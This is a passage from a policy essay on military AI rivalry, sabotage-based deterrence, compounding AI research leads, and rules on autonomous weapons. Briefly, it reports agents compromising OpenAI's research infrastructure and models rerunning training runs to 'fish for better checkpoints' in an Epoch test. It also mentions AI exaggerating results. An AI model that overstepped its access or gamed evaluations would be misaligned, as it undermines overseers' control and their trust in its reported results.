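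James Fearon, another contributor, rejects the first assumption. He argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test the attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. If Fearon is right, general AI would not give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, and much of the reason for racing disappears. But this would slow the race only if governments believed it. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they think AI can do, and that a false fear could be enough to start a war.

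### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like an attempt to gain a decisive advantage. The attacks might escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. If every country expected this, none would pursue such a project far enough to make the attacks necessary.

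This scheme threatens to make an AI project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the scheme can therefore work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They think governments would try to sabotage such projects anyway, so it would be better to have warnings, inspections and agreed steps. The clearest trigger they give for attacking a project is a large group of AI systems doing AI research without people.

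The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this trigger comes too late and would be hard to spot. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually without any one step seeming to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a shift from human to AI researchers inside a company would be harder to detect than a blackout.

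MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage usually only delays development. If a model is damaged, developers can restore a saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The MIRI essay also describes war games about AI in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI.

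A government also has little reason to stop in advance if the only penalty for continuing is losing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this objection to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who noted that a government loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed. If success were worth a hundred times the project's cost, a government would gain on average by trying, unless sabotage succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still slow a determined country by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that the country's refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else.

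The defences that keep spies from stealing a model also keep saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says the arrangement would require each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects, but suggests that governments could improve both abilities. Governments would have to leave their most valuable projects partly exposed to their main rival for years.

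Wildeford also criticizes the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and a co-author doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. A narrow lead might therefore make an attack less likely, because the weaker side can still hope to catch up. In Armstrong's model, a wide lead is safer, but the model leaves out the possibility that a country far behind will bomb the leader.

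### Who pays for general AI

The strongest objection to the argument is that companies are already building general AI for commercial reasons. In October 2026 Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon planned about 220 billion dollars in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to 205 billion, Microsoft about 170 billion and Meta up to 145 billion. The four American companies' plans total about 740 billion dollars, though not all of it is for AI.

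| American spending | Billions of dollars | Four companies' 2026 plans as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 request | 54.6 | 14 |
| Wider access to Maven, 2027 request | 1.5 | about 490 |
| 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, combined limit | 0.8 | 925 |

The largest military figure is mostly for drones and other autonomous systems, so it is a poor measure of spending on general AI. The contracts with the four developers are a closer match, but at their planned rate the companies would spend the contracts' full value in less than ten hours. This comparison is rough, because the contracts pay for services and the companies spend most of their money on buildings and equipment. If the Pentagon cancelled all of these contracts, the pace of research would probably change very little.

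Armed forces could still speed up AI development in other ways. Turchin and Denkenberger note that armed forces seldom fund basic research but have sometimes taken over and accelerated promising fields, such as nuclear weapons, rockets and computers in the 1940s. Brundage expects private companies to stay in the lead, with governments helping through subsidies, security assistance and faster approval of data centres. That help may matter more than the contracts, since even a well-funded company can wait years for permission to build.

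A government could also merge its country's leading laboratories into a single project. In Armstrong's model this is usually safer, because it leaves fewer teams and the best one is likely to have a larger lead. But it would give foreign governments one obvious target and a good reason to think the project was military.

Military rivalry may contribute most by raising enmity. A company that loses a race for customers loses money, but it can buy or copy the winner's product. A government that expects to lose its independence if a rival succeeds will regard that success as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.3, the leader can take every precaution. If military rivalry raises enmity to 0.9, then even without any military spending, the leader's safety falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

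Some politicians already use this reasoning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. They might have opposed regulation anyway, since companies also have commercial reasons to dislike it. Military influence would be clearer if a government dropped a safety rule that its own companies were willing to accept and gave a foreign rival's progress as the reason.

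## Whether a small lead grows when AI does AI research

A lead compounds if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. A lead in AI may compound more strongly than a lead in most technologies because developers can use AI to do AI research. A country a few months ahead would then have better AI systems doing its research, improve faster than its rival, and keep widening its lead. Small leads have rarely grown this way, so the claim needs a mechanism and some evidence.

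### A lead in time and a lead in capability

A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A lead in capability is how much more capable the leader is today. If capability doubles every T months, a leader who is L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead in time | Capability doubles yearly | Doubles every six months | Doubles monthly |
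|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.50 times | 2.24 times | 128 times |

A leader three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles yearly, and 8 times as capable if it doubles monthly. A country's lead in time can therefore shrink while its lead in capability grows. If its lead falls from seven months to two while the doubling time falls from a year to a month, it goes from being 1.5 times as capable as its follower to 4 times.

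A pause also sets a developer back further when AI progress is faster. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped one stage of training on its next models for two weeks. Other research continued, but a two-week halt to all progress would have left the company's AI about 3 percent less capable than it would otherwise have been if capability doubled every year, and 27 percent less capable if it doubled every month.

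These calculations only work if capability is measured in a unit that can meaningfully double, such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day. Test scores seldom work that way, and military success does not rise in proportion to the amount of research an AI does.

### When the gap widens

Let A be the capability of a developer's AI, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^(1+r).

Here k stands for the developer's people, money and chips, and r for the net effect of using AI in research. Better AI speeds up the work, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. If the speedup outweighs the added difficulty, r is positive and progress accelerates. If they cancel out, r is zero and capability doubles at a steady rate. If the difficulty outweighs the speedup, r is negative and each doubling takes longer than the last.

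The table compares two developers with the same k, one three months behind the other. In each row, the leader's capability doubles over the first year.

| Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | At the start | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| r = 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| r = −1 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

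The follower stays exactly three months behind in every row because it goes through the same stages as the leader, but the capability gap that those three months represent varies. With r = 1, the leader's first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. By the end of the second year the equation gives an infinite capability, so it can apply only until chips, data or something else runs out.

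Copying works against this. Suppose the follower also closes part of the gap by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or training on its models' answers. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two capabilities, c the rate at which copying closes the gap, and g the current growth rate. For small gaps,

dx/dt ≈ (rg − c)x.

The gap widens if rg is larger than c, stays the same if they are equal, and closes if rg is smaller. It therefore widens only if the leader's capability doubles in less than r times the time copying takes to halve the gap. If copying halves the gap every six months, capability must double in under six months when r is 1, and in under three months when r is 0.5.

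A leader may also have more chips and researchers, and so a larger k. Suppose r is zero and the leader would double its capability every year on its own, while the follower would need two years. Without copying, the gap would grow forever. If copying halves the gap every six months, it settles at a ratio of about 1.28, a lead of roughly four months. A similar process may explain how China has stayed about seven months behind the United States with much less computing power.

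A leader can make itself harder to copy by keeping its best research model to itself. If it sells the model, its rivals get much of the same help with their research.

Nobody knows the value of r. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, imagine a million AIs that are each better than the best human researchers, and ask how much faster AI would improve. They argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would help most. In a July 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, discusses a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

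### A simulation of two blocs

A developer's lead can also grow through money, which the growth equation leaves out. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates a leading bloc and a following one, each with AI capabilities, an economy that uses them, and computing infrastructure. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, as in the equation when r is positive. In accumulation, the leader earns more from AI and spends the income on chips, which improve its models and let it use them more widely, so it earns still more. Accumulation can continue even if the technology spreads fairly freely. The simulation also includes a loop in which wider use produces data that improves the models, but this loop almost never led to dominance by itself.

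The simulation covered 4,000 combinations of assumptions. A run counted as decisive if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 percent of runs were decisive, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted. About 96 percent of those involved an intelligence explosion, while 82 runs, or 2 percent of all runs, reached the threshold through accumulation alone. The median time to reach it was about 10 years with an explosion, though a few runs took only three, and about 14.5 years with accumulation alone.

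The follower could respond with what the study calls full stack denial, which slows the leader's research and restricts its ability to expand. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, denial prevented a decisive outcome in over 90 percent of accumulation cases but in only 12 percent of intelligence explosions. A weaker policy adopted early generally worked better than a stronger one adopted late.

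The 90 percent figure applies only to a rare kind of case. If the 12 percent also refers to a fivefold gap, denial would have prevented about 15 percent of all the decisive outcomes. It may have prevented so few partly because the follower acted only when it noticed a gap in income. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's research could be far ahead before such a gap appeared. A government that watched capabilities instead might do better, but it would also need some means of denial, and a follower seldom controls the leader's supply of chips.

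The 40 to 60 percent is a share of the combinations tested, not the probability that a real lead will become decisive. The study describes its results as structural rather than as forecasts. It leaves out allies and other countries, which might trade with the follower or join it. It also models income rather than military power, so a decisive outcome in the simulation does not mean that rivals would be unable to resist, since a country with a hundredth of its enemy's income may still have nuclear weapons.

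### Signs that research is speeding up

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed unaided 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

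AI can increase research activity more than it speeds up progress. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa calculated in one of METR's *Notes* that this implies coding agents have made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR had no control group, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

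OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, has sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, since each further reduction normally takes more compute than the last.

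A jump like this could come from AI doing research or from people finishing delayed work. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the time of the jump as two years of research arriving together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was little better on this measure. Part of the sevenfold increase therefore reflects the unusually slow period before it. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.

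Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Two broad capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in loss. To explain the gap between loss and capability, METR researchers hypothesized in a lightly reviewed note that models differ in how well they use longer answers (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

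AI research has very probably become faster in 2026, and AI is probably part of the reason. But to estimate r, researchers would need to know how much of the speedup AI caused and whether each better model adds more to the growth rate than the one before. A single burst of delayed human work would lower the loss just as quickly without compounding.

### What the agents still cannot do

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method on its own. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had to improve on a strong existing method and do every step itself, from the idea to the analysis. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

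On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training considerably, and adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15 percent. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

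Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still did not match it, so the idea was hard to implement as well as to come up with. This test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. OpenAI staff sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate important pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they were working on rejected both results.

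AI agents are much better at some research tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks AI does badly limit overall progress more as it improves at the others. Suppose AI speeds up three quarters of a research project tenfold and cannot help with the rest. The whole project goes only 3.1 times faster, and it would go only four times faster even if the automated part took no time.

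Computing power is another limit. A thousand artificial researchers can propose experiments very quickly, but both the experiments and the researchers need chips to run. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said that computing already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. It found that each researcher was running more experiments, but the company's supply of computing had also grown. If chips become the main constraint, r falls, and a leader's advantage depends more on its data centres than on how clever its models are.

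Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A government's evidence about whether a rival's lead has begun to compound may therefore be least reliable when the government most needs it.

### From better AI to military power

Armed forces have to turn a better model into something they can use. Suppose a new drone takes 24 months from the first idea to a trained unit: six for design, six for testing, nine for production and three for training. If AI made the design instant and halved the testing, the drone would still take 15 months. A rival that started three months later but built its drones three months faster would field them at the same time.

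Testing may be especially hard to shorten. A developer whose AI exaggerates its results needs people to check them, and a mistake in a weapon is more serious than one in a research paper. Integration takes time for the same organisational reasons that delayed the US Navy's use of radio. Software is the main exception, because a force can send a better jamming program or targeting model to equipment it already has, and a cyberattack may need no new equipment.

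In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts that even general AI would overcome the ordinary difficulties of war. He argues that greater intelligence would not guarantee victory, because enemies avoid being predictable and so no strategy always wins. In rock, paper, scissors, even a perfect player wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded, but French and British generals might have noticed it in time and cut off the attackers. An AI might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed. Early military AI would probably also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

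Weisiger accepts that an AI that fights faster than people would have real advantages, but points to Ukraine, where each side answers a successful weapon with countermeasures, some as simple as netting. Enemies target the most useful systems first, and modern firepower is so heavy that little survives for long. An army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its equipment, so its manufacturing capacity would limit how much it gained from AI. Nuclear weapons would still protect the core interests of the countries that have them. Weisiger concludes that the first country to use general AI in war would gain less than many people expect, and that governments that understood this would have little reason to race or to attack a rival's project.

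Weisiger's argument from unpredictability is strongest when both sides have roughly the same weapons. Intelligence doesn't help against an opponent who plays rock, paper, scissors at random, but it can help one side invent weapons that change how a war is fought. Weisiger acknowledges this possibility when he discusses AI that could disable an enemy with a cyberattack or make the whole battlefield visible, including hidden nuclear weapons.

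The best reply to Weisiger combines those possibilities with a compounding lead. His evidence from Ukraine comes from two sides that innovate at similar speeds. If one side instead introduced a new technique every week and the other needed six weeks to counter each one, about six techniques would be uncountered at any time. A leader whose income had also grown for ten years, as in the simulation, could build more factories and so replace equipment faster. Weisiger's points about countermeasures and production therefore apply well to a narrow lead, but less well to one that has been compounding for years.

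Nuclear weapons are a stronger objection, because a follower does not need to keep up to deter an attack. Suppose it has 100 launchers, and the leader can destroy each one with 99 percent reliability. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent reliability it is about 90 percent, but few governments would accept a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation to win a dispute.

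The calculation fails if one cause can disable every launcher at once. A cyberattack on the systems that carry the order to fire is therefore more worrying than better sensors that find launchers one by one. Weisiger replies that no AI can reliably get into computers disconnected from outside networks. Much then depends on how thoroughly nuclear states have disconnected theirs, which outsiders cannot check.

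Most countries have no nuclear weapons, however, and a lead could be overwhelming against one of them well before it was decisive against a nuclear power. Weisiger points out, though, that the United States could not impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq, despite having ample military power in both. People might also resist a conqueror harder if they suspected that its messages came from a superior AI.

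## Rules that come early or late

The rules governments use to try to steer military AI are also path dependent. Officials train staff, approve weapons and draft later laws around whichever wording came first, and people who have learned that wording have reasons to keep it. The timing of a rule therefore matters as well as its content.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of timing rules in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A rule about dust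 would not have reduced crashes or exhaust fumes.

In a 2000 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that institutions reinforce themselves much as Arthur's technologies do. A rule takes effort to set up, people get better at working with it, and it becomes more useful as others follow it. Pierson also thought that politics lacks some of the pressures that correct mistakes in markets. A poor rule usually has no competitor, so people can't abandon it as customers abandon a poor product. Politicians may leave office before a reform shows benefits. And people who write rules often make them hard to change so that their successors can't undo them.

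American policy on military AI has been less stable than Pierson's account might suggest. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) traces how the US government has tried to control the companies behind autonomous weapons. It first built up expertise jointly with them, then relied on loose guidelines, then tried to build more of its own capacity, and finally turned to binding rules. Johansen and Kruck argue that the approach kept changing because strict control makes companies less inventive, while loose control leaves them free to build the wrong things or sell to rivals, so officials are never satisfied for long. But the wording of the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons has barely changed since 2012.

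### The Pentagon's directive

That rule, Directive 3000.09, came early. When Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012, development of autonomous weapons was just beginning and few rules governed them, according to the Arms Control Association. The Department of Defense directive, titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

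Three senior officials had to approve most weapons that chose their own targets, once before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that attacked only targets a person had selected were exempt, but if such a weapon was on a drone and the radio link failed, it could not go on to select new targets. Terminal guidance of the kind used in Ukraine would therefore have been exempt, whereas a drone that searched for its own targets after losing contact would have needed approval. Supervised defences for ships and bases were also exempt, as long as they did not select people as targets. The deputy secretary could waive most of the review, but not the legal part, if there was an urgent military need.

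The directive does not define "appropriate". An officer who approves each strike exercises judgement, and arguably so does one who orders a group of drones to attack any tank in a valley that afternoon. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy did not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also does not cover cyber weapons or mines. Because it is department policy rather than law, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

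The Department of Defense rewrote the directive in January 2023, after ten years. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a new working group to help officials through the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. One official called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change" in a department article. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had kept the phrase about human judgement and missed a chance to make it clearer.

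Some of the changes did respond to new technology. In 2012 the exemption for defensive weapons covered only those protecting bases and vehicles with people in them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) extends it to weapons that protect drones. It also requires senior officials to review a weapon again if a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or missions takes it beyond what they approved.

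The phrase may soon become law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would stop a future defence secretary from dropping the standard, but it would leave "appropriate" undefined. Pierson's theory would predict this, since officials and contractors already know the phrase and senators can agree on it without starting again. But the phrase may also have lasted because it is good. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the directive's basic approach "remains sound". As with Maven, we can't tell from the phrase's survival alone whether it lasted because of merit or lock-in.

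Other countries have settled on different words. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners use three formulas. The more each country builds its training and legal reviews around its own formula, the harder it becomes to agree on a common one.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats also started early, working through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held their first meeting in May 2014. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017, and in 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. In 2023 the members asked the experts to draft elements of an agreement by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

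Self-directed weapons already existed by the time the members met for their review conference in November 2026. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

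The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the drafts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an agreement with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone.

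Under the decision of 21 November, the experts have 2027 and 2028 to write an agreement, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia has a point, because a commander who releases a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may already be breaking the law. Most governments at the conference replied that the people who wrote those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. The laws do not settle, for example, how far in advance a person may decide on an attack.

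Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The change of verb may matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty, whereas here Russia and the United States can object first to the text and then, if they accept it, to making it binding.

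Consensus is difficult even without determined opponents. If each of the 128 members independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28 percent. The consensus rule lets every member block obligations it does not want, so the members with the most to lose from new obligations will not give it up.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. More than 120 countries have endorsed a treaty as a goal, according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons. But a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the countries most likely to use these weapons.

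Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a rule on military AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare AI with nuclear missiles in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone's software will wait for a pilot to choose the target. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that AI may have changed by the time diplomats finish negotiating. They think it may be too soon for arms control, and discuss confidence-building measures, such as countries being more open about their military AI research. These would limit very little, but they could give governments better information for writing a rule later.

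### Policy made by contract

Contracts can also set military AI policy. If a supplier accepts "all lawful purposes", the contract adds no limit beyond the law. Few laws deal specifically with autonomous weapons, and the directive on human judgement is a policy that the Pentagon can change, so the contract can allow more over time without anyone renegotiating it. A supplier's own restriction, by contrast, applies even where no law does. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led the Pentagon to order Claude's removal, would have worked this way.

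The case for leaving such decisions to elected governments is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". A company could impose a bad limit as easily as a good one, for example by refusing to let its model help defend an ally. Suppliers' limits also create a practical problem when a headquarters combines models from three suppliers in one workflow, because staff have to obey the strictest terms of all three, and any supplier may change its terms when its contract comes up for renewal.

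Suppliers can answer that they know best where their models fail, and that refusing to sell a product for one purpose is different from governing an army. Their limits cover only their own products. If Congress has passed no rule, removing a supplier's limit leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the weapon, not to elected legislators. Legislators have the better claim to decide, and that is a reason for them to pass a law, but it is not a reason for suppliers to accept every lawful use in the meantime.

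A buyer can escape a supplier's limits by changing suppliers, if it can manage the switch. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon made agreements with other AI companies that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, according to Toh and Mullins. But in late October they still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude, and doubted that it had stopped depending on Anthropic's technology. Easy switching protects a ministry from lock-in, but also lets it choose the supplier with the loosest terms. Restrictions at the platform layer would be harder to escape. Toh and Mullins note that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development.

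### Do early bans hold better?

Blinding lasers are the usual example of a successful early ban. By 1995 several countries had worked on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning the use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled one of its laser programmes that autumn. China, Russia and the United States eventually joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale.

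Governments acted on anti-personnel mines much later, after armies had laid tens of millions of them. In 1996 the same convention tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and far fewer people now die from mines than in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack.

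The early ban on blinding lasers has held better than the later ban on mines, but this may be because mines are more useful, not because of timing. A blinding laser does little that a rifle cannot, whereas mines are a cheap way for a small army to slow an invasion along a long border. A better test of timing is an early ban on a weapon that turned out to be useful. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. The ban lapsed, aircraft improved, and in 1907 Germany, France and Russia were among the powers that refused to renew it. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911.

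These three cases suggest that an early ban can stop a weapon few armies want but will not hold for long against one they find valuable. Jamming and scarce manpower make self-directed weapons useful, so they look more like aircraft and mines than blinding lasers. Stop Killer Robots particularly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Even that narrower ban would cover something armies value, since about half of the points that Ukrainian drone units earn are for hitting soldiers. The mine ban shows that a late rule can save many lives, even if some of the largest armies ignore it.

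### When the definition is wrong

An early rule can lock in a mistaken definition. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, defining the weapon by the delivery method they expected. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, so Germany could argue that it had fired no projectile.

Definitions of autonomous weapons carry a similar risk. Jurist cites UN guidance that defines them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software such as Maven can propose hundreds of targets for an officer to approve. If the officer has only a few seconds for each, the strikes fall outside the definition, even though the software has made most of the decision. The Pentagon's directive has the same weakness, because it covers weapon systems but probably not separate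 software that recommends targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, and observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Supporters of early rules reply that a review clause lets governments correct such mistakes. How well this works depends on the clause. The 2012 directive required a senior official to review its guidance "as necessary", with no date, and the department took a decade to revise it. A fixed date would have forced a review sooner. But in a treaty that needs consensus, a scheduled review may achieve little. If a correction has a 28 percent chance of passing at each review, and reviews come every five years, it will take 18 years on average. It could take longer, because a country that benefits from a loophole will probably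 object every time.

The clause also has to specify what happens if governments can't agree. Keeping the old text in force leaves the mistake in place, but if the rule expires, as the ban on bombing from balloons did, a country that has come to want the weapon can just wait for the rule to end.

Negotiators can avoid some of these corrections by defining a weapon by its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so it applied to the Novichok nerve agents before its members added them to the official list in 2019. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lasted partly because it is similarly broad, but it is much easier to satisfy than a ban on poison. The experts in Geneva could combine a broad standard with a list of specific limits, such as how long a weapon may search for targets without new approval, and let a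 large majority of members update the list. Russia and the United States would first have to give up their veto over the list.

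## Keeping alternatives available

The power to revise a choice is worth little if no alternatives remain. A defence ministry can maintain a second approach while it uses the first, but this costs money and the ministry may never need the second. The benefit is option value, which is what a buyer gains from being able to choose later, when it knows more.

Suppose a defense ministry can maintain a second method of guiding drones for 20 million dollars. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the enemy will learn to defeat the main method, in which case having the second one ready saves 300 million. The expected saving is 30 million, so the ministry gains 10 million on average. It would break even if the chance of the enemy defeating the main method were 20/300, or about 6.7 percent.

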